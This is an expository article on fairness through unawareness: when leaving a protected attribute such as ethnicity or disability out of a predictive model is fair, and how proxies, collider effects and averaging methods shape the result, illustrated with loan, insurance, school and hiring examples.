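# Fairness through unawareness: when a prediction should ignore a protected attribute and when ignoring it harms the person

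## What it means for a prediction to ignore a protected attribute

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a prediction about a person is fair if the statistical or machine-learning model that makes it does not use a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a trait, such as ethnicity, sex or disability, for which law or morality restricts unequal treatment.

Suppose a bank wants to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to repay. It has data on income, savings and past loans. It could also use the applicant's ethnicity, but it leaves this out because it believes such a trait should not count in a judgement about a person. A school wants to find out early which pupils will have difficulties with learning, so that it can give them extra teaching. It has marks, attendance records and teachers' comments. It also knows which pupils have a disability, but it leaves this out for the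 same reason. Both institutions have followed the rule exactly, but it is harder to say whether both have treated people fairly. The answer depends on some distinctions that people usually don't make when they talk about "ignoring" a trait.

### Predictions, decisions and causes

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses A for the protected attribute, X for the person's other features, Y for the outcome and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") for the model's prediction of Y. For the bank, A is ethnicity, Y is whether the applicant repays, and Ŷ is the estimated chance of repayment. For the school, A is disability, Y is whether the pupil has difficulties, and Ŷ is the estimated risk of them. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given and warn that Y may reflect historical bias. For instance, if no teacher noticed a pupil's difficulties, the records list that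 pupil as having none.

An institution often turns a prediction into a decision by setting a threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a lender that approves everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off. The school does something similar when it offers extra teaching to every pupil above a certain risk. The school's decision is supportive because it gives help to the people at risk, while the lender's is exclusionary because it denies them a loan. This difference can affect whether an error seems unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a tool that wrongly flags Black prisoners more often than white prisoners as likely to reoffend. That seems unfair to the Black prisoners if a flag keeps them in prison, but not if it brings them beneficial services.

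The two cases also differ in what causes what, which a causal diagram can show. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. In the framework that Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each variable also has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it (its "parents") and from background factors outside the diagram. Intervening on a variable means removing its equation and setting its value directly, as an experimenter does in a randomised trial. The causal effect is the resulting change in variables further along the arrows.

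A correlation requires much less. In an example from the same paper, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and also have more accidents. An insurer could use red paint to predict accidents because the two are correlated, but repainting a car would not make its driver safer. The diagram has one arrow from aggression to colour, another from aggression to accidents, and none between colour and accidents. A correlation may also hold in one data set and not in another. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an insurer whose customers show a positive correlation between a protected attribute and other features, while a second insurer with different customers might find a negative one.

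Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, draws the bank's case with no arrow from ethnicity to either repayment or the prediction. The school's case, if the disability does make difficulties more likely, has an arrow from disability to difficulties but still none from disability to the prediction. These arrows are assumptions about the world that people can dispute. In a loan example from Kusner and colleagues, the protected attribute does affect default, because a prejudiced employer turns the person down, and without a job the person is less able to repay.

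### The rule and its origin

Under fairness through unawareness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes to make decisions. Any function that computes Ŷ from X alone meets this definition and is called a blind predictor. A function that also receives A is called an aware predictor. In a diagram, a blind predictor has no arrow running directly from A to Ŷ. A path through X may remain, because some features are proxies that carry information about the attribute, as a postcode may about ethnicity.

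Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, give nearly the same definition but apply it to the prediction process. Suppose the school runs a model that doesn't use disability, then has a specialist see every disabled pupil, whatever the score. The school meets this definition but violates the earlier one, because its decision uses disability. Gajane and Pechenizkiy's definition is more useful here because it separates the estimate from what an institution does with it.

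The meaning of "explicitly" is also disputed, although the definition itself concerns only the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about a hiring model that has no data on sex but favours people who studied mathematics. If being a man consists partly in being someone whom others steer into mathematics, then deleting the label has not made the model unaware of sex. Others reply that sex and the signals of sex remain distinct.

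Fairness through unawareness concerns only a model's inputs, whereas most other fairness criteria concern its outputs. Demographic parity holds when groups receive favourable predictions at equal rates, as when a bank's model approves the same share of applicants from each ethnic group. Calibration holds when scores match actual frequencies in every group, so that about 30 per cent of the people in each group who are assigned a 30 per cent risk have the outcome. A model that is not given the protected attribute may satisfy both, one or neither of these criteria. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues propose, compares a person's prediction with the one the same person would have received had the attribute been different.

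Computer scientists took up blindness largely to argue against it. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) imagine a protected group whose culture steers its most talented students toward science and engineering and the less talented toward finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that wants the most talented people but doesn't know this may select for economics. It will then pick the wrong members of the protected group, even if it maintains demographic parity. The error comes from ignoring group membership, because the same feature means different things in the two groups. Dwork and colleagues propose treating similar people similarly, with similarity defined by a task-specific measure that is public and open to debate. That measure may need to take the protected attribute into account.

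Five years later, Hardt and colleagues used the phrase "fairness through unawareness" for a naive approach that ignores all protected attributes, and called it ineffective because other features can reveal those attributes. Their examples are race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status. Neither the list nor the rule distinguishes disability from race.

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues gave unawareness some support in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, a 2016 workshop paper. They argued that fairness depends partly on how a decision is made, and proposed measuring it by the share of people who think it fair to use all of a model's features. This measure is broader than unawareness, since people may object to features that no law protects. They asked 100 American workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk about nine features for predicting whether a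 defendant will reoffend. Only 21 per cent thought it fair to use race and 26 per cent gender, compared with 95 per cent for the number of prior offences. A model that used only prior offences was right in 63.0 per cent of cases, compared with 68.1 per cent for the most accurate model and 55.6 per cent for one with no features.

When respondents were told that the feature would make the estimate more accurate, support for using race doubled to 42 per cent and support for using gender rose to 55 per cent. A good part of the objection to using gender therefore seems to have rested on the belief that it would not improve accuracy. The respondents may not represent the public, however, and they were judging a prediction that can keep people in prison. Nobody asked them about disability or about a prediction used to help someone.

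### Why the rule appeals

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has a "compelling simplicity", and *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019), which uses it as a baseline, describes it as "extremely simple to guarantee". An auditor can check it from the list of inputs alone. To check demographic parity or calibration, the auditor would have to know each person's ethnicity or disability, which the institution may never have recorded. Calibration also requires waiting to see who repays.

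The rule is also close to the ordinary idea of impartiality. An examiner who marks scripts without names cannot favour anyone, and a blind model seems impartial in the same way. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) quote a "twin test" from the researcher Žliobaitė, in which two twins who share every characteristic except gender should receive identical predictions. A blind predictor passes automatically, because equal X gives equal Ŷ. The test assumes that the twins are alike in everything that bears on the outcome. That assumption is easy to accept for two applicants of different ethnicity with the same finances, but it needs justification for two pupils with the same marks when one has a disability.

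People who face such models often propose the rule themselves. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people with no AI training a credit-rating model and asked them to write their own criteria for whether it was fair. The model was built on a standard German data set with 20 features. The researchers explained the features, the idea of legally protected traits and eight existing fairness metrics, then helped each participant turn a notion of fairness into something measurable. The participants produced 47 criteria. Ten of these, from nine people, required that certain features be left out of the model's training altogether, even though the software had no option for this. One participant asked about gender and foreign-worker status, "Wouldn't it just be fair to just not collect it at all?"

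Luo and colleagues note that this resembles fairness through unawareness, except that participants also wanted to exclude unprotected features, such as whether the applicant had a telephone. In several cases, they objected to a feature because they considered it irrelevant. One participant wanted gender, telephone and the purpose of the loan left out because they had no bearing on the ability to repay, but could understand some bias over age, since some age groups do carry a higher risk. The sample is small and comes from one university's circles, and the study concerns only credit. It is good evidence that people see exclusion as fair in a case like the bank's, but it doesn't address a case like the school's.

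### The average behind a blind prediction

Leaving out an attribute changes a prediction in a way that one formula captures. Take all the people who share the same features x. The most accurate single prediction for them, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is their average outcome, E[Y | x]. (If the outcome is yes or no, this average is simply a probability.) An aware predictor can do better by splitting these people into groups and using each group's own average, E[Y | x, a]. The two are connected as follows:

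E[Y | x] = Σₐ P(a | x) · E[Y | x, a]

Here P(a | x) is the share of group a among people with features x, and the sum runs over all groups. Lindholm and colleagues use the formula to analyse insurance prices. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, derive it from the law of total expectation, the rule that an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. A blind prediction is therefore a weighted average of the predictions an aware model would make for each group.

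Suppose that, among drivers with a certain record and type of car, men cost an insurer an average of 500 euros a year and women 300, and that 70 per cent of these drivers are men. A blind model, which has no data on sex, predicts 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 300 = 440 euros for each of them. If the averages were the same among drivers with another type of car but only 20 per cent were men, the model would predict 340 euros. The predictions differ because the type of car changes the weights given to the averages for men and women.

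If men and women with the same features cost the same, the weights make no difference and the blind and aware predictions coincide. Zhang and colleagues give the general condition that the attribute adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example in which a protected attribute has a correlation of 0.9 with another feature, but dropping the attribute changes no price because the condition holds. The condition can hold even for an attribute that has a causal effect on the outcome. If poor eyesight caused accidents only by lowering driving ability, and the model had an exact measure of driving ability, then data on eyesight would add nothing.

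When the group averages differ, the blind prediction differs from each group's average by the gap between the two averages times the other group's share. In the first set of drivers, the gap is 200 euros, so the prediction is 60 euros too low for the men (0.3 × 200) and 140 euros too high for the women (0.7 × 200). The error is larger for the group that is less common among people with those features. Across all the drivers the errors cancel, so the insurer's total is correct.

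## The standard case: an attribute that has no effect on the outcome

A blind prediction differs from an aware one only when people with the same features have different average outcomes depending on their group. Many people expect no such difference between ethnic groups in loan repayment, and Beigang gives this as a standard case of fair prediction. He considers it fair, and even morally required, for a bank to leave ethnicity out, because ethnicity has no effect on a person's creditworthiness.

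The argument runs as follows:

1. Ethnicity has no effect on whether a person repays a loan.
2. A prediction about a person should rest only on what bears on the outcome.
3. So a prediction of repayment should leave ethnicity out.

Beigang supports the second premise by drawing on the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, who holds that discrimination can wrong people by failing to treat them as individuals. A landlord might, for example, judge from an applicant's religion that they won't pay the rent reliably, and disregard their secure job and references from previous landlords. The landlord has relied on group membership and ignored evidence about how the applicant has chosen to live. Beigang concludes that a protected attribute may influence a prediction only as far as it is relevant to the outcome, and he measures relevance by causal effect. If ethnicity has no causal effect on repayment,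 it should not influence the prediction.

"Bears on" could also mean "is evidence of", which is weaker than "causes". Lenders rely on many features that are evidence of repayment without causing it. An unpaid phone bill from two years ago may not make anyone miss a loan payment today, but it is a sign of how the person manages money. If banks could use only causes, they would have to discard much of a credit file. If evidence is enough, the first premise must be that ethnicity is not even evidence of repayment, which is different from saying that it is not a cause. Beigang avoids the problem by applying the causal test only to protected attributes, but he then needs a reason to hold ethnicity to a higher standard than a phone bill. The landlord case gives part of that reason, since people have some control over their bills and none over their ethnicity.

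### Whether ethnicity affects repayment

The first premise may be false. In Kusner and colleagues' loan example, the employment diagram shows ethnicity affecting default only through employment. Qualified people get the job unless they belong to the disfavoured group and meet a prejudiced employer.

Suppose each person applies to one employer, half of employers are prejudiced, and 5 per cent of employed people and 25 per cent of unemployed people default. Among qualified people in the favoured group, everyone finds work and 5 per cent default. In the disfavoured group, only half of the qualified people find work, so 15 per cent default. On the definition of a causal effect that Beigang uses, ethnicity is a cause here, even if one would attribute the extra defaults to prejudice instead, because a different ethnicity would have given the same person a different chance of defaulting. The first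 premise therefore fails, and the argument no longer rules out the bank's use of ethnicity.

Evidence from the United States also counts against a simple version of the premise. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They studied a credit score that predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on any account. By law, the score can't use race, income, address or age. In 2020 it averaged 719 for white Americans and 621 for Black Americans. Among people aged 35 to 42 with the same score of 650, 61 per cent of Black people and 47 per cent of white people fell that far behind within the next four years. Race therefore adds information that the score lacks. Bakker and colleagues estimate that including this information would widen the average gap between the two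 groups from about 100 points to about 130.

These figures don't establish that race causes late payment, or how. Differences in income and wealth explain at most 10 to 35 per cent of the repayment gaps that Bakker and colleagues found between groups. They compared children who moved at different ages and attributed more than half of the differences between hometowns to where people grew up, but they have only suggestive evidence that this extends to race. Their outcome is also broader than the bank's, since the most common late payments are on bills such as phone and electricity. Still, a bank in the United States can't assume that ethnicity is unrelated to repayment, or that a credit file already captures any relation.

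People who still want the bank to leave out ethnicity need a reason that holds even when the predictions are accurate. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman describes Darnell, who earns less than he should because employers discriminate against him for his race. If a lender refuses him a home loan because of his low salary, it adds to the harm of that discrimination, and its reason for refusing is a result of the discrimination. Hellman calls this compounding injustice and counts it as a moral reason against the refusal, though the lender's interest in being repaid may outweigh it.

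A lender would also compound injustice by using a protected attribute directly, if the attribute predicts repayment because of past discrimination. Hellman's example is sex, which may be correlated with creditworthiness because employers pay women less. This supports leaving ethnicity out, but it also counts against using many of the model's other inputs, because discrimination may have affected Darnell's credit history, health and marriage prospects as well as his salary.

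Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, thinks that inequality along racial lines does special harm. It leads employers and others to use race as a sign of ability, and people who expect to be turned down then have less reason to acquire skills. Allocating loans by even perfectly accurate predictions would reproduce the pattern. On this view, the case for intervening depends on the harm the pattern does rather than on the history of a person's disadvantage, so it would be just as strong if the pattern had come about innocently.

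Because Eidelson's objection depends on consequences, it can favour strict lending. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new Black borrowers lost their homes, the pattern might get worse. Both accounts replace the claim that ethnicity is irrelevant with a concern about how a refusal affects people who are already disadvantaged. That concern applies to decisions that exclude people, and gives little reason to withhold an attribute from a prediction that helps them.

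### Three meanings of "no effect"

The claim that an attribute has no effect on an outcome can mean three things:

- A does not cause Y: changing a person's ethnicity would not change their chance of repaying.
- A is uncorrelated with Y: ethnic groups repay at the same rate overall.
- A adds nothing to X: among people with the same features, ethnic groups repay at the same rate.

The bank can be sure that leaving A out will change no prediction only if A adds no predictive information to X. It can't be sure of this just because A doesn't cause the outcome or isn't correlated with it.

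In the employment diagram, ethnicity causes default and is correlated with it. But in both groups, 5 per cent of employed people and 25 per cent of unemployed people default, so if the bank knows who has a job, a model without ethnicity makes the same predictions as one with it. Both models are still unfair, because they give lower scores to people whom employers turned away out of prejudice.

Kusner and colleagues describe a similar structure in their version of a dispute over admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. They assume that sex affects which course people apply for, and that only the course affects their chance of admission. Suppose one course admits 60 per cent of applicants and another admits 20 per cent. If three quarters of men apply for the first and three quarters of women for the second, the university admits 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent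 of women, though each course admits both at the same rate. A model that has data on the course gains nothing from data on sex. Kusner and colleagues find this disparity acceptable if applicants control their choice of course. Applicants don't control a prejudiced employer's decision, but in both diagrams the attribute affects the outcome only through a feature in between, so statistics alone can't determine which of the two is fair.

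Confusing these meanings can also lead to mistakes about causes. Beigang argues that ethnicity does not cause crime because differences in crime rates between ethnic groups vanish when researchers control for certain socioeconomic factors. If so, ethnicity adds nothing to a prediction that already uses those factors, but it may still affect crime through them. In the employment diagram, the difference in default rates also vanishes when one controls for employment, even though ethnicity caused the difference. To rule out a causal effect, one would also have to know that ethnicity doesn't affect the socioeconomic factors.

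### The red car

An attribute can also add information to X when it neither causes the outcome nor is correlated with it. In the full version of their red car example, Kusner and colleagues assume that aggressive drivers and members of one racial group are both more likely to drive red cars. Members of this group are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can't observe aggression, so it uses the colour of the car to predict accidents.

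Let U be a driver's aggression, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let A be 1 for the half of drivers who belong to the group that prefers red and 0 for the other half. A is independent of U. X is a score for how red the car is, and Y is the risk of an accident, measured from the average:

X = U + 2A

Y = U

Both groups have an average risk of 0. The insurer fits a linear regression, which chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. If it uses both X and A, the regression gives

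Ŷ = X − 2A = U

This predicts every driver's risk exactly. The weight of −2 on A removes the part of the colour score that comes from the group's taste in cars.

If the insurer leaves A out, the weight on X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, because U is the only thing X and Y share. The variance of A is 1/4, so the variance of X is 1 + 4 × 1/4 = 2. The weight is therefore 0.5. Since X averages 1 and Y averages 0, the prediction is

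Ŷ = 0.5(X − 1)

Four drivers show the difference:

| Driver | True risk (U) | Colour score (X) | Aware prediction | Blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver outside the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average driver in the group | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive driver outside the group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful driver in the group | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first two drivers are equally careful, but the blind model assigns them risks that differ by 1 (one standard deviation) only because they belong to different groups. Its predictions differ by the same amount for any two equally aggressive drivers from different groups. The last two drivers have equally red cars and receive the same prediction, although one is much more dangerous than the other.

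A more flexible model would narrow the gap but not close it. If aggression follows a bell curve, 88 per cent of the drivers with a colour score of 2 belong to the group and have a risk of 0, while the other 12 per cent are outside the group and have a risk of 2. The best blind prediction for all of them is the average, 0.24. For drivers with a colour score of 0, it is −0.24.

Kusner and colleagues prove the result for any linear model of this form in which all the effects are nonzero. Regression on X and A always recovers the driver's true risk, while the prediction from X alone always shifts with the driver's group. They conclude that omitting the attribute "may introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world". Of the two models, only the one that includes A meets their criterion, counterfactual fairness.

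Group membership improves the prediction here because a red car has two possible explanations, the driver's aggression and the taste of the driver's group. If the insurer learns that the driver belongs to the group, aggression becomes a less likely explanation. In a causal diagram, X is a "collider", a variable with arrows from both A and U. Two independent causes of a collider become correlated among cases where the collider has the same value. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature like A a suppressor variable, because it improves predictions without being predictive on its own. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on measuring how much each feature matters to a prediction, describes suppression and collider bias as "two sides of the same coin".

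The same pattern appears in a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, where a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need the patient's age to identify an unusual reading. Including age keeps the model from treating a reading that is normal for the patient's age as a symptom, and it doesn't make the model rate older people as more likely to be ill.

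This makes aware models hard to audit. An auditor who found a large weight on race in the insurer's model might suspect discrimination, but Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a protected attribute only to remove variation from other features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), which examines tools that explain AI models' predictions, contrasts suppressors with confounders. A confounder affects both the outcome and another feature, while a suppressor affects only the feature. In practice the tools do not distinguish the two, so an auditor needs to know the causal structure as well as the weights.

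### When omission is harmless and when the attribute corrects another feature

Leaving out A changes no best prediction exactly when E[Y | x, a] = E[Y | x] for every combination of features and group that occurs. For a linear regression with a single feature X, the condition is that

Cov(A, Y) · Var(X) = Cov(A, X) · Cov(X, Y)

If A is uncorrelated with Y, the left side is zero. The right side is zero only if A is also uncorrelated with X, or if X is useless for predicting Y. In the red car example neither is true, since Cov(A, X) is 0.5 and Cov(X, Y) is 1. So a bank that uses one feature, such as income, can't justify leaving ethnicity out just by showing that all ethnic groups repay equally often. It would also have to show that income is unrelated to ethnicity.

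A model needs the attribute as a correction when the attribute shifts a feature that the model uses as evidence of something unobserved, without a matching shift in the outcome. Suppose that belonging to the group raised accident risk by an amount η, so that Y = U + ηA. The weight on A in the aware model would then be η − 2, the effect on risk minus the effect on colour. If η were 2, the weight would be zero even though race affected accidents, and the insurer could leave race out without changing any prediction.

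The insurer could also avoid the need for the correction by measuring aggression directly, perhaps with a device that records harsh braking. Race would then add nothing to the prediction. Race would also add nothing if the insurer stopped using colour, but the model would then predict the average risk for everyone. Its average squared error would be 1, compared with 0.5 for the blind model that uses colour and 0 for the aware model. The groups would receive equal predictions, but careful drivers of every race would pay more to cover aggressive ones.

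The same problem can arise at the bank. Suppose prejudiced employers pay one ethnic group less for the same work, and the bank treats salary as a sign of dependability. A member of that group who earns 30,000 euros may be more dependable than others who earn the same. A blind model underrates this person if dependability matters for repayment, but if only the money matters, ethnicity adds nothing to the prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a feature's relation to the outcome can differ between groups, and they recommend fitting a separate model for each group when the outcomes are accurately measured. Blindness forbids this, so the two drivers with equally red cars must pay the same price.

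One compromise is to use the attribute while fitting the model and then remove it. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) proposes this for a model of salaries that depend on education and, unfairly, on ethnicity. Suppose each year of education adds 1,000 euros to a salary, while minority employees receive 4,000 euros less than others with the same education. Half of the employees belong to the minority, they have two years less education on average, and the standard deviation of education across all employees is two years. A regression on education alone would estimate the effect of each year at 1,500 euros, because the estimate would include part of the ethnic penalty. A regression that includes ethnicity gives the correct 1,000 euros, and the company can then remove the 4,000-euro penalty from the model.

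The same procedure makes the red car predictions less fair. Removing the −2A from the aware model leaves X, or X − 1 once the insurer adjusts the average back to zero. The two average drivers now receive −1 and 1, twice the gap that the blind model gave them. A fair salary model should drop the weight on ethnicity because it measures an unfair penalty, but a fair insurance model that uses colour has to keep the weight on race because it corrects for a taste in car colour.

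The condition for harmless omission also holds when people's other features reveal exactly which group they belong to, because no two people from different groups then share the same features. In that case, a sufficiently flexible blind model can reproduce every prediction of the aware model, including any unfair ones.

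## Why a model can still use an attribute it was never given

Other features seldom reveal exactly which group a person belongs to, but they often give a good indication, which a model can use even if it was never given the attribute. Whether such a model is "unaware" depends on the definition. The word can mean that the attribute is not an input, that it has no influence on the prediction, directly or indirectly, or that the inputs hold no information about it, so nobody could use them to guess a person's group.

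Fairness through unawareness guarantees only that the attribute is not an input. The attribute can still influence the predictions through other features. A model can also receive the attribute without its predictions depending on it. In the red car example, the aware model has data on race, but its predictions vary only with aggression. A bank could block the attribute's influence by removing all information about it from the inputs, but it would have to discard addresses, names and much else.

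### How a proxy replaces the attribute

Suppose a bank has 2,000 borrowers, half from group 1 and half from group 0. In group 1, 30 per cent default, and in group 0, 10 per cent, wherever they live. The borrowers live in two neighbourhoods of equal size. Group 1 makes up 80 per cent of East and 20 per cent of West, which gives these numbers of defaults:

| Neighbourhood | Group 1 | Group 0 | Everyone |
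|---|---|---|---|
| East | 240 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 260 of 1,000 |
| West | 60 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 140 of 1,000 |

A model that receives both group and neighbourhood predicts a default risk of 30 per cent for group 1 and 10 per cent for group 0. It gives neighbourhood no weight, because neighbourhood makes no difference within either group. If the bank removes group, the model can use only neighbourhood, and its best predictions are 26 per cent for East and 14 per cent for West. A borrower who moved from East to West would be as likely to default as before, but their predicted risk would fall by 12 percentage points.

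The 12-point difference between the neighbourhoods' default rates comes entirely from group membership. Each neighbourhood's rate is 10 per cent plus 20 points times the share of group 1, which gives 10 + 16 = 26 per cent in East and 10 + 4 = 14 per cent in West. In the averaging formula, neighbourhood changes only the weights P(a | x). Neighbourhood had no role in the aware model and became a proxy for group when the bank removed group from the inputs.

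The blind model overstates the risk for group 0 members in East (26 per cent instead of 10) and understates it for group 1 members in West (14 per cent instead of 30). On average it predicts 23.6 per cent for group 1 and 16.4 per cent for group 0, a gap of 7.2 points, compared with 20 for the aware model. More proxies widen the gap. If first names indicated the group as well as neighbourhood does, and independently of it within each group, a model with both features would have a gap of 10.6 points. With enough such features, the blind model's predictions would be close to the aware model's.

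The bank would not discover this by checking accuracy, because a proxy can look like any other useful feature. The prediction matches the default rate in each neighbourhood, and dropping neighbourhood from the model would make its predictions less accurate.

Deleting all proxies is rarely practical, because many of them also help predict the outcome for other reasons. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, contrast native language with diabetes. Where only one ethnic group speaks a certain language, language may add little to an insurance model except information about ethnicity. Diabetes directly raises health costs, but it may also be more common in some ethnic groups. The researchers want the insurer to keep diabetes in the model without using it to infer ethnicity.

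Their numerical example uses invented data on smoking and gender. Women make up 85 per cent of smokers and 30 per cent of non-smokers, and they claim more often than men in both categories. A model that isn't given gender predicts 0.229 claims for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker. Some of that difference is due to smoking, and some to the fact that a smoker is probably a woman.

### Averaging the attribute out

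To separate the two, Lindholm and colleagues first fit an aware model. For each customer, they then compute the prediction for every possible group and average these predictions, using the same weights for everyone:

Ŷ(x) = Σₐ P(a) · E[Y | x, a]

The only change from a blind prediction is that P(a), the group's share of all customers, replaces P(a | x), its share among customers with the same features, so the features no longer affect the weights. In the neighbourhood example, everyone receives a prediction of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 per cent. In the smoking example, women make up 45 per cent of all customers, and the predictions become 0.200 claims for smokers and 0.184 for non-smokers. The surcharge for smoking falls from 0.053 to 0.016, so about 70 per cent of the blind model's surcharge reflected gender.

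The economists Pope and Sydnor had proposed essentially the same procedure in 2011. Lindholm and colleagues warn that the new prices may not cover the insurer's costs. In the smoking example, the prices add up to 110.8 expected claims, compared with 112 actual ones. The shortfall is small, and the insurer can correct it by raising all prices.

The insurer needs data on the attribute to fit the aware model, but it may have no right to ask for ethnicity, or many customers may decline to give it. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that needs the attribute for only some customers. It takes the other features as inputs, produces a separate price for each possible group, and also learns to predict the group where the data lack it. On synthetic data with complete records, it was about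 as accurate as a conventional network. When many records lacked the attribute, it did much better than a conventional network trained only on the complete ones.

Averaging can also make predictions less fair. In the red car example, it has the same effect as removing race from the fitted model. The correction for taste in colour disappears, and the gap between equally careful drivers is 2, compared with 1 in the blind model.

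The causal diagrams show why the method works in one case and fails in the other. If the attribute is the only common cause of a feature and the outcome, averaging at fixed weights gives the effect of changing the feature itself. This holds for neighbourhood, where the effect is zero and everyone correctly receives the same prediction. In the red car example, aggression is also a common cause of colour and accidents, and averaging over race does not adjust for aggression. Lindholm and colleagues say that causal arguments support their formula only if claims follow a certain causal structure. An insurer that applies it without knowing the structure may remove a correction rather than a proxy.

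In later work, Zhang and colleagues separate the attribute's influence along different causal paths, so that an insurer could block some paths and keep others. A model free of proxy discrimination can still treat groups differently on average. Lindholm and colleagues found that the standard price in one such model met none of the three most popular criteria of group fairness.

### Using the attribute only in training

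Other methods aim directly at equal results. During training, the algorithm uses the attribute to measure how far the model's decisions differ between groups, and penalises the difference. The finished model receives only the other features. A bank that uses such a model can approve similar shares of each ethnic group while saying that it never considers an applicant's ethnicity.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that using the protected attribute openly would achieve most of what a blind model, one not given the attribute, achieves, and do it better. They start with redundant encoding, where the other features reveal the attribute exactly, so a blind model can do whatever an aware one does. They see no reason for the law to treat the blind model as less suspect.

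When the features only partly reveal the group, a model trained to reduce the gap between groups favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, of whom the women averaged 5 years' experience and the men 11. The old hiring rule considered only experience. Women also had longer hair on average, which had no bearing on the job. A method that used gender only during training brought the hiring rates of men and women close together by giving weight to hair length. The resulting model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

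Hair length is an artificial feature, but the same thing happened with real applications. Lipton and colleagues used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers introduced a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other features, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance. A model trained with the penalty rejected 43 applicants whom an unpenalised model would have admitted. Five of the 43 were women, and all five had features more typical of the male applicants.

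*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the method benefits applicants in subfields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, at the expense of those in subfields with more men, such as machine learning. A woman who enters a male-dominated subfield is therefore worse off for having done so, and this incentive could reinforce the pattern the method was meant to correct.

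Lipton and colleagues prefer to give the model's risk estimates to a decision-maker who applies a different threshold to each group. They prove that no other rule with the same acceptance rates is more accurate. Once the number of people to accept from each group is fixed, choosing anyone other than those with the highest estimated chance of success replaces a stronger candidate with a weaker one. Thresholds also preserve the ranking within each group, and the decision-maker can set them so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a place.

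The comparison covers five public data sets. The table gives the rate of positive predictions in the protected group as a percentage of the rate in the other group, so 100 means equal rates. The thresholds are set so that accuracy matches that of the training-only method.

| Prediction | Protected attribute | No correction | Training-only use | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Gender | 31 | 29 | 53 |
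| Response to marketing | Marital status | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit card default | Gender | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49 | 84 | 100 |

The training-only method did well on the marketing data but made the disparity slightly worse for income and credit. Lipton and colleagues tested one such method, which relies on an approximation, so a better one might narrow the difference. But their proof covers every rule without access to the attribute, so no such method could beat the thresholds. The proof assumes that the decision-maker has accurate probabilities, which are harder to get for small or badly sampled groups.

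Another reason to keep the estimate separate from the decision is that a model trained with a penalty no longer outputs the probability of the outcome, and it is unclear what its scores mean. A bank that wants equal approval rates can still start from estimates of risk made without the penalty. It must then use the attribute openly when it decides, which training-only methods are supposed to avoid.

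### Correcting for an inferred attribute

An institution that lacks the attribute when it makes a prediction might try to guess it from the other features and then correct for the guess. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows that this generally fails to produce demographic parity between the true groups.

In the neighbourhood example, suppose the bank labels everyone in East as group 1 and everyone in West as group 0, then shifts its predictions until both labels have the same average. The model also uses income, which makes its predictions 4 points higher for true members of group 1 than for true members of group 0 within each neighbourhood. The shift doesn't change this gap because it applies equally to everyone in a neighbourhood. The labelled groups now have equal averages, so an auditor using the same labels would find no disparity,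 but the true groups still differ by about 2.6 points.

A better correction uses the probability that a person belongs to each group instead of a single guess. Generali Lince and colleagues build on a result by Divol and Gaucher about the most accurate blind predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Its prediction for a person depends on the ordinary blind prediction and on

Δ(x) = P(A = 1 | x) / P(A = 1) − P(A = 0 | x) / P(A = 0)

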